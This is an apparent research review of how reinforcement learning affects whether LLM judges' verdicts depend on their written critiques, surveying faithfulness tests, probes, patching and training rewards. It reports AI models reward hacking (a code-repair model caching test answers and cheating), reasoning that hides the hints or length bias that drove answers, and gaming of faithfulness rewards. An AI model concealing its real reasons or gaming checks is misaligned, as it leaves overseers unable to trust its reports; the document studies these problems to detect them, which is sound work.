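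The training may also have been too weak to change much. In the original configuration, all the samples earned the same reward in about 15 groups in 16, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal. In the correctness-only run that the paper reports in detail, the model's macro-F1, a score that gives speaking and silence equal weight, fell from 0.536 to 0.520. A later run with more varied samples cut the share of uninformative groups to about 3 in 16, but performance still didn't improve. The paper gives no content contrast for that run.

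Judges can learn much more than this from the same kind of reward. For example, the smaller J1 judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose by 16 points. The six runs are therefore weak evidence of what happens to dependence when training succeeds. They are better evidence about noise, because runs can differ by 18 points even when the model has hardly improved.

#### When the decision forms

Mendi and Bent also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the decision from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.664 just before the reasoning began, and a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.631. After the reasoning, probes scored 0.976. Nearly all of this increase came in the last quarter of the reasoning.

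The model therefore seems to have settled its decision late, at least on the short, reconstructed conversations used here. On full conversations, the probes detected a modest signal before any reasoning. After training with either reward, the decision was still hard to detect before the reasoning and easy to detect after it, with no noticeable change. A probe can't establish that the model used the information it detects, but the early scores should have gone up if training had taught the model to decide in advance.

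For anyone testing a judge, the late increase is another reason to test the second half of the critique separately.

The model's stated reasons also changed, in the opposite direction from those of the judges trained by Wang and colleagues. Each conversation has a label for the kind of help it needs, such as a correction or a definition. The model's stated reason matched this label in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% after training for correctness and 47.4% with the bonus. Two human annotators chose the same category for only 38.3% of a sample, so the labels are unreliable and the improvement may not be real. But there is no sign that the reasons became worse or that the decisions came to depend on them more.

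A judge would differ most from Qwen3-8B in the verdict it gives without a critique. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent, which helps to explain why filler changed 40% of its decisions. Judges often do well without a critique, so filler should change fewer of their verdicts, and the content contrast would probably start lower.

#### An earlier comparison

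In 2024, Lobo and colleagues ran similar tests before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of medical questions, one set of commonsense questions and the GSM8K math problems. Only the GSM8K examples included reasoning steps.

They kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a model's reasoning steps and either deleted the rest or replaced it with filler. In a third test, they reworded the last steps. Each time, they recorded how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the original reasoning. They conclude that faithfulness fell on average across the four datasets, and that the problem mostly affected smaller models trained on data that needs little or no reasoning.

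Like a verdict-only reward, training on answers alone ignores the reasoning. But these models practised answering without writing anything first, which should strengthen their direct answers, whereas a judge in reinforcement learning writes a critique before every verdict. The study is useful mainly as an early sign that training on outcomes can make answers depend less on written reasoning, and its models are now several generations old.

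### Reasoning and answers that come apart

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is more useful because it plots measurements over the course of training. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to answer questions about counting and spatial relations in images. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and the format alone earned 0.1. At intermediate checkpoints, Qwen3-32B checked whether the conclusion of the model's reasoning matched its final answer.

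Accuracy rose during training, but agreement between reasoning and answer generally declined, even on ordinary questions. Adding geometry problems, where the answer often depends on explicit reasoning, raised accuracy on most benchmarks but didn't prevent this decline. Neither did training on examples that contained misleading captions or false starts to the reasoning. Rewarding the model only when its answer was right and its reasoning agreed with that answer helped keep the two consistent. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data.

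Zhao and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but state clearly that it is only consistency between the reasoning and the answer. Still, a growing number of contradictions is some evidence that the model is basing its answers on something other than the stated reasoning, most likely the image. A judge could similarly base its verdict directly on the two responses, which remain in its context while it writes.

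The researchers also began some of the model's reasoning with a false claim and let the model continue, much like the continuing version of an injected-error test. Accuracy on these questions rose during training. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose too, so some of the gain must reflect general improvement.

Results from five finished models, which other developers had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, suggest another explanation. When the models' reasoning began with a false claim, many of their right answers followed reasoning that pointed to a different answer. The models that resisted these false starts best also had the least consistent reasoning, even on ordinary questions. They seem to have often ignored the false claim rather than corrected it. A judge's flip rate under injected errors could fall for the same reason.

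The researchers also replaced the models' reasoning with a short, empty remark. This changed accuracy by −2.3 to +6.2 points across the five finished models and five benchmarks, so the written reasoning often made little difference to how many answers were right. In the researchers' own training runs, answers given after the empty remark became more certain from checkpoint to checkpoint, although the training data never included the remark. Similarly, a judge trained only with critiques might become more decisive in its direct verdicts, so the margin of those verdicts is worth tracking.

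I would not assume that any of these effects would be the same size in judges. These models are known to have difficulty using images, and reading two written responses directly may be much easier for a language model.

#### Faithfulness that rose and then levelled off

Reinforcement learning on outcomes can also make reasoning more faithful in another sense. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into prompts and measured how often a model that used a hint acknowledged it in its reasoning. During outcome-based training, that rate rose at first, then levelled off well below 100%.

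This measures disclosure, so the increase doesn't show that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. It does count against the view that rewarding outcomes steadily makes reasoning less informative. The shape of the curve also matters, because if dependence in a judge rose early and then stayed flat or fell, comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss the change entirely.

### A selector that stopped reasoning

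The most extreme result comes from a task that resembles judging. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small models (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters) to read a mathematics problem with five candidate solutions and give the final answer. The prompt told the model to evaluate the candidates carefully and identify the correct one. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise.

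At all three sizes, the outputs became much shorter early in training. By the end, the thinking section often contained little more than a placeholder copied from the instructions to show where the reasoning should go. The same placeholder can't help a model choose between different solutions, so there is no need to edit the text in these outputs to find out whether its content matters.

The models still performed well. The 3B version averaged 56.1% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for taking the most common of the five answers. Versions trained to answer without a thinking section were only slightly less accurate. Most of the right answers were copied from one of the candidates, so the models were mostly selecting an answer, as a judge does. On GSM8K, the 3B model was right on 93.3% of problems and had copied the answer on 87.7%.

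Qi and colleagues think the thinking shrank because the candidate solutions already contained detailed reasoning, so the model gained little from writing more. A judge comparing two worked solutions similarly has detailed reasoning to read, whereas two poems or two pieces of advice contain no explanation of why one is better than the other. If this explanation is right, dependence on the critiques could fall faster for mathematics comparisons than for open-ended ones in the same run, which is another reason to plot them separately.

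The selector also had advantages that a judge lacks. With five candidates, it could learn to favour an answer that several shared, which is impossible when there are only two responses and they disagree. It also started from small base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may have had few useful reasoning habits to lose.

In J4R, Xu and colleagues trained a 7B judge whose outputs instead grew by nearly half. Its reward also combined a right answer with correct formatting, so the reward alone evidently doesn't determine whether the text grows or almost disappears. The two studies differ in starting model, task and number of responses, and no published comparison seems to vary these one at a time. The longer text also doesn't show that J4R's verdicts came to depend more on its critiques.

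## What the curves can and cannot show

If a judge's content contrast falls from 30 points to 10, one kind of edit changes fewer of its verdicts than before. The judge may have improved, its critiques may have got worse, or the test may have become less sensitive. We can't tell which from the fall alone, and each explanation calls for a different response from the people training the judge.

### Reasons for a falling curve

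At least five changes in a judge can lower the curve, and a single run may contain several of them.

| Possible change | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge now reaches the right verdict directly | Accuracy of direct verdicts, and how often the judge follows its own opposing critiques | Direct accuracy rises, and the judge follows opposing critiques as often as before |
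| The judge has learned a surface shortcut | Comparisons where the shortcut favours the worse response | Direct accuracy rises overall but falls on these comparisons |
| The critiques have become generic | The pairing test, and early critiques given to the late judge | Readers can't match critiques to comparisons, but early critiques still sway the late judge |
| The verdicts have become more confident | The shift in the margin | Edits move the margin as far as before but flip fewer verdicts |
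| The judge resists corrupted text better | Injected errors that are easy or hard to verify | The flip rate falls much more for the easy errors |

The accuracy gained by writing a critique is easy to measure but can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that between early and late training a judge's accuracy on comparisons rises from 62% to 74% when it gives its verdict directly, and from 75% to 78% when it writes a critique first. The gain from the critique shrinks from 13 points to 4, even though the judge has improved both with and without one.

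The gain also doesn't determine how many verdicts the critiques change. It equals the share of comparisons where the direct verdict is wrong and the later one right, minus the share where the reverse happens. Two late judges, P and Q, could have the same accuracies:

| | Early judge | Late judge P | Late judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict wrong, later verdict right | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Direct verdict right, later verdict wrong | 7% | 2% | 10% |
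| Gain in accuracy | 13 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Verdicts that differ | 27% | 8% | 24% |
| Share of wrong direct verdicts that the judge corrects | 53% | 23% | 54% |

Q's verdict changes after a critique nearly as often as the early judge's did, but its gain is small because more of the changes are for the worse. P's verdict rarely changes. P may be writing critiques that agree with its direct verdict, or writing opposing ones and disregarding them. The experimenter can find out which by giving P opposing critiques of the same comparisons. If P follows them as often as the early judge did, it has learned to reach good verdicts directly and still uses what it writes.

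Direct accuracy can also rise because the judge learns a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response. Editing critiques can't distinguish a shortcut from real improvement, because the judge needs its critique less in both cases. *Opening LLM Judges* includes a simple warning sign, the accuracy of a classifier that sees only response length. The classifier predicted people's preferences 96% of the time on RewardBench 2 but only 52% on JudgeBench, so a judge that learned to exploit length could do very well on RewardBench 2 without reading closely. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the response that looks better on the surface is the worse one, choosing the shorter response agreed with people 79.9% of the time, while the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time.

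An experimenter should run such a classifier on the held-out comparisons before training starts. If length predicts the label, the experimenter should create one subset in which the longer response wins half the time and another in which it usually loses. If direct accuracy rises from 62% to 74% overall but falls from 50% to 35% on the second subset, this suggests the judge is using length as a shortcut. The same method works for bulleted lists or a confident tone.

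To check whether critiques have become uninformative, the experimenter can measure how uncertain an outside model remains about the verdict after reading only the critique. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use entropy for this purpose with models that solve problems. For a critique c and an outside model q,

H = −Σ q(v | c) · log₂ q(v | c),

where the sum runs over the two verdicts. If the outside model gives one verdict a probability of 95%, the entropy is 0.29 bits. At 55% it is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But "Response B is clearer" also leaves little uncertainty, so low entropy doesn't rule out generic critiques. The pairing test is still necessary for those.

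Confident verdicts can make some probability-based measures unreliable. Jia and colleagues compared a model's distribution over answers before and after they blocked the answer's access to the reasoning, using science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 54.3%, yet blocking the reasoning shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less. They take this as a sign that the measure is unreliable, but the measure could be right, because a model can acknowledge a hint without depending on its reasoning. Their evidence about confidence is stronger. In a model trained to repair code, a related measure that blocks the prompt instead of the reasoning varied erratically with the model's certainty.

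They prefer to measure how strongly a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. The critique's share of the total sensitivity is

S = Σ_critique g_t / Σ_all g_t,

where g_t is the size of the effect at token t. In their tests, the prompt's share, calculated in the same way, varied more smoothly with confidence than the measure that blocks the prompt. That result doesn't directly cover the critique's share, which adds up the effects of all the critique's tokens and so could grow merely because the critique got longer. Both shares also describe tiny changes, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole sentence becomes false.

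If the judge has become better at resisting corrupted text, its flip rate should fall mainly for errors that are easy to verify. In a hypothetical run, the rate might fall from 30% to 8% for those errors but only from 30% to 28% for errors that are hard to verify. If both rates fell to 8%, better checking would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### Rising and flat curves

A curve can also rise because the judge has come to depend on the critique's format, for example on reaching a conclusion in the usual place. Cutting or replacing the text would then change more verdicts even if the reasons mattered no more than before. The control edit corrects for this only if it disrupts the format as much as the test edit does.

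The position of a single sentence can also change the scores substantially. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence that revealed the answer at different points in a model's reasoning and left the other steps unchanged. Depending on the position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the injected-error score from 0.36 to 0.54. A judge that learned to state its preference in its last line instead of its first could therefore show a rising curve without using its reasons any differently. Recording where a preference first appears in each critique, and repeating the test with those statements removed, would show whether this had happened.

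A transplant can separate obedience to a stated preference from the use of reasons. In this invented example, the judge follows opposing critiques more often at the end of training:

| Verdict follows an opposing critique | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own critique | 50% | 75% |
| A critique of another comparison | 30% | 70% |
| Gap | 20 points | 5 points |

The late judge follows a critique of an unrelated comparison almost as often as a relevant one, so most of the first row's large apparent increase in dependence comes from the judge accepting whichever answer the text favors. The judge has become easier to mislead, and its reasons explain less of its verdicts than before.

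A flat curve may hide two changes that cancel out. Suppose the direct verdict and the verdict after the critique disagree on 40% of comparisons at step 0 and on 20% at step 400. If an edit to the critique flips 40% of those cases at step 0 and 80% at step 400, and never flips the others, the overall flip rate is 16% both times. The critique changes the verdict on half as many comparisons by step 400, but editing it flips those verdicts twice as often. Plotting the cases where the verdicts agree separately from those where they disagree shows this. Similarly, the writer and reader grid shows when better critiques offset a less responsive reader.

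If the line is flat and close to zero, the edits may also be too weak to change a verdict that does depend on the critique. To check, the experimenter can remove the two responses and repeat the edits, so that the judge must base its verdict on the critique alone. If the verdict still doesn't change, the edits are too weak.

### A critique can drive the verdict and hide its cause

Even a large content contrast, with every rival explanation ruled out, would not show whether the critique discloses what influenced the judge. If a date label leads the judge to praise Response B as more thorough, and that praise decides the verdict, then the verdict depends on the critique, but a person reading the critique can't tell that the date label had any influence.

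Causal mediation analysis can measure this. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, apply it to hints in multiple-choice questions. For a judge, let x be the comparison without the label and x′ the comparison with it. Let c and c′ be the critiques that the judge writes in each case. Then

direct effect = P(B | x′, c) − P(B | x, c)

indirect effect = P(B | x, c′) − P(B | x, c).

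Suppose the judge chooses B with probability 0.40 when there is no label. Adding the label but keeping the old critique raises this to 0.48. Leaving the label out but inserting the critique written when it was present raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.62. The direct effect is 8 percentage points and the indirect effect is 22, so most of the label's influence passes through the critique, even if the critique never mentions a date.

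Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind in three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Even so, when the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured some answer, part of its effect was indirect, passing through the reasoning, in every model and task. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when tags in the prompt stated the answer outright, and generally smaller when black squares marked the answer in the prompt's examples.

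Many researchers call reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may only be incomplete, and note that other tests often give different results. When they replaced each text that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for the smallest Llama model with the black squares as the hint. The models ranked differently on a test that makes them unlearn individual reasoning steps. Gemma scored low on that test but high when its text was replaced.

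Across 16 samples of the reasoning, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference with the other hints.

A text that doesn't mention the hint may still have affected the answer. But replacing a whole text with three dots to test this also changes its format, and some answers may have changed for that reason. The model that checked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones, although the conclusions held for texts with no hint words at all. For someone auditing a judge, calling the omission incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness changes little, because an auditor usually sees one critique per verdict and will mostly miss a bias that appears in one critique out of 16.

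Tapwal and colleagues looked for hidden influences on judge models. They had one language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then showed the pair to five small judges with no labels, correct labels, inverted labels, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

Tapwal and colleagues then examined explanations from comparisons where adding labels did not change the verdict. They checked whether each explanation's wording was closer to a description of the label favoured by the condition or to the opposite description. The favoured label did not depend on which summary the judge chose. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label's description, as were 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most 10% of the other judges'. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the higher percentages as a sign that explanations changed to fit the labels. But an explanation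 unrelated to either label could be closer to either description, so a percentage below 50% is weak evidence of such a change.

Their padding experiment is more persuasive. Under the ordinary prompt, adding fluent but redundant text to one summary shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the added length. When the judges wrote notes on each criterion before scoring, the shift was at most 2 points, and 15% to 26% of the explanations used such language. A judge that praises a padded summary for its "detail" gives a reason that sounds legitimate and conceals the length bias. But under the ordinary prompt the judges gave their verdicts before their explanations, so these explanations couldn't have caused the verdicts.

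Jia and colleagues call reasoning necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known. They note that necessary reasoning can still omit something important. A training report therefore needs a separate curve showing how often critiques disclose what influenced the verdict. At each checkpoint, the experimenter can add a cue such as a date label, find the comparisons where it changes the verdict, and count how often the critique acknowledges the cue in those cases.

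### What probes and patching add

Activation probes and patching examine the judge's internal states, which text edits can't reach directly. *Opening LLM Judges* separates three claims about information in those states: that a probe can decode it, that changing it can change the verdict, and that the judge used it to reach the verdict. The paper gives evidence for the first two but leaves the third open.

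On the adversarial LLMBar comparisons, the judges' verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Some of the probes' accuracy came from length and similar features. After the researchers removed the influence of nine such features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about the better response that their verdicts did not reflect, so a probe's accuracy is not evidence that a judge uses the information the probe finds.

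Patching gives better evidence about what causes a verdict. The researchers copied activations from a run with the responses swapped and found the earliest layer at which this changed the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the network, whereas reading the verdict directly from the activations didn't work until 91%. Failing to read a verdict at an early layer therefore doesn't mean that the verdict is still undetermined. These depths are approximate because the study tested only ten layers per judge on a small sample. The researchers also switched off selected attention heads, which are small components that move information between tokens. This reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off random heads.

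An intervention that changes the verdict may not show what the judge normally uses, because it may create a state that the judge rarely enters on its own. For example, a large change along one direction in the activations might reverse the verdict, even if the activations hardly vary along that direction during normal judging.

The judges in this study gave verdicts without critiques, so testing dependence would require judges that write a critique first. At each checkpoint, the experimenter could train a probe on activations from just before the critique to predict the judge's verdict. If the probe's accuracy rises, the judge may increasingly be deciding before it writes the critique. Alternatively, the judge's verdicts may only have become more accurate, because a probe that detects the better response would then predict them more often. Testing the probe on comparisons where the verdict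 is wrong helps to distinguish these explanations.

The experimenter could then patch the same early activations twice, once letting the judge write a new critique and once keeping the old one. If the verdict changes only with a new critique, the early activations probably affect the verdict through the text. If it changes in both cases, they can affect the verdict without changing the text.

Blocking attention doesn't fully settle whether a verdict depends on the critique's text. Jia and colleagues prevented the answer from attending directly to the prompt, so it could draw only on the reasoning. But the model had read the prompt while processing the reasoning, so its internal states at those tokens could carry information that the words do not express. A judge's verdict might likewise depend more on the activations at the word "clearer" than on the word itself. Running the judge again on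 the critique's text, without the responses, avoids this problem.

### Turning a test into a reward

If verdict-only training lowers dependence, rewarding the judge for passing the tests may not restore it. Mendi and Bent added a bonus for decisions that changed after truncation, but it did not raise the content contrast. Yu and colleagues found that such rewards can also damage the reasoning.

Gemma-3-4B was trained with GRPO for 300 steps on number grids and on logic puzzles about siblings, friends and colleagues. All versions earned a reward for correct answers and correct formatting. Some could earn more on correct answers if their reasoning scored well on a test. The early-answering reward was the share of five cuts to the reasoning that changed the answer. The injected-error reward was the share of five inserted mistakes that changed it. A third reward measured how far cutting the reasoning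 short moved the probability of the original answer.

Yu and colleagues also proposed a reward of their own, CRoS, which shuffles the reasoning steps without changing their content. Each line counts as a step. The method draws two shuffled versions and keeps only orders that differ enough from the original. Four steps in the order 2, 4, 1, 3 would qualify, since half of the pairs have changed places. The score is

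F = ℓ(original) − average ℓ(shuffled),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to the original answer. The method ranks the correct samples in each group by F and adds between −0.3 and 0.3 to their reward.

The table gives accuracy on five unseen types of puzzle, the average length of the reasoning, and how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.

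| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% |
| Right answers only | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| Plus early answering | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% |
| Plus probability change after truncation | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% |
| Plus injected errors | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% |
| Plus CRoS | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

A truncation reward gives the model a higher score when shortening its text changes its answer. The model can earn it by withholding the decisive point until the last line. The models in this experiment instead learned to write short texts with little useful content, so the final answer was partly a guess and could change after any cut. Only 27% to 30% of their texts explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under CRoS. The incentive to write this way could be stronger for a judge, because a judge that guesses between two verdicts whenever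 its critique is incomplete will change its verdict at about half of the cuts.

The injected-error reward is higher when the model is misled, which discourages it from correcting mistakes. Words that signal self-correction, such as "wait" and "actually", appeared in 12% of its texts, compared with 18% after training on right answers only. On a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. A judge trained this way might show a rising error contrast while becoming less able to catch its own false claims.

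CRoS avoided these problems, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of test questions from 100 to 500 per puzzle type, its lead over training on right answers shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3. The model also adopted misleading hints more often (21.8% compared with 13.9%) and refused fewer unanswerable questions. A judge that behaved the same way would follow misleading labels more often, even though it would also acknowledge their influence more often.

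CRoS is a doubtful measure of dependence for judges, for two reasons. First, many critiques consist of separate remarks, such as "Response A omits the price" and "Response B answers both questions", and a verdict can depend on every remark without depending on their order. The score would then be near zero, and rewarding it might push the judge to write critiques whose order matters. Second, the frozen starting model reads the critiques, so the score reflects how the trained model's text affects the starting model. The trained model could disregard its own text and still earn the reward.

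#### Filtering out text after the decision

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to remove reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. They forced an answer after each step, labelled everything after the first correct answer as redundant, and trained a probe to recognise such text from a frozen model's activations. During GRPO, a sample with a high probe score earned no reward and had no effect on the update.

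On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of outputs that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4.1, which never saw the probe's scores, judged 73% of the filtered model's outputs to be faithful, up from 49%. A penalty on length raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so shortening alone doesn't explain the result. Changes on the other three tasks were small or started from rates near zero. The final model solved slightly fewer programming problems (18.3% compared with 21.4%), although its best score during training was higher.

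The method measures when the answer becomes available, which Parekh and Goyal distinguish from whether the reasoning is logically valid or caused the answer. It would need major changes to work for a judge, because a forced guess between two responses is right about half the time, and the method would often label most of a critique as redundant. If the judge's verdict without a critique was already right, the method might label nearly the whole critique as redundant, and the judge would learn to write almost nothing.

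#### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same and change which parts of a sample can update the model's weights. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning tokens directly update the weights, which should encourage the model to put what it needs into the reasoning.

One experiment applied the changed update to a code-repair task where a model could pass the visible tests by storing their answers in a lookup table. Ordinary training produced many such solutions, and the model's reasoning almost never mentioned the trick. With the changed update, the reasoning revealed it far more often, but the model still cheated. In a separate run on mathematics problems, models trained with the two methods reached similar accuracy and followed wrong hints about equally often when tested. As ordinary training went on, the reasoning for answers that followed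 a hint became less likely to mention it. Under the changed update, about 90% of the reasoning for such answers continued to mention the hint, at least implicitly.

This approach has an advantage for judges because it doesn't reward them for changing a verdict after an edit. But so far it has succeeded mostly in disclosure, and none of these experiments trained a judge. Whichever method developers choose, they should keep at least one test out of training. For instance, if the reward is based on injected errors, transplants and a disclosure test can show whether the judge has learned anything beyond how to react to them.

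### Defensible uses

The curves can't prove that a critique gives the real reasons for a verdict. They are better suited to informing decisions that people can revisit after looking more closely.

The safest use of the curves is to trigger an investigation. Before training, developers might decide to investigate if the content contrast drops by 10 points and the interval for the change excludes zero. They would then run the checks for a falling curve and read critiques from the affected comparisons. A false alarm takes a few hours of work, so the test doesn't have to identify the cause. But the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the judge is sound, since a shortcut or an undisclosed bias can develop while the curve stays flat.

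Comparing training methods requires several runs of each method from the same starting model, with the same comparisons and editing model. Some flaws in the test will then affect both methods equally and cancel out. They won't cancel out if one method produces much longer critiques or more confident verdicts, so the results have to include critique length and verdict confidence. A difference in contrast is most convincing when it appears in at least two kinds of test and the judges have similar direct accuracy.

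It is also defensible to stop at the last checkpoint before the contrast falls below a fixed limit, as long as later checkpoints are only slightly more accurate. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest contrast would favour lucky measurements. If nine checkpoints had the same true contrast and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest measured value would exceed the true value by nearly 4 points on average. The developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on new comparisons. Repeatedly adjusting the training recipe to improve the same curve would also in effect turn the test into a reward, though more slowly than training on it directly.
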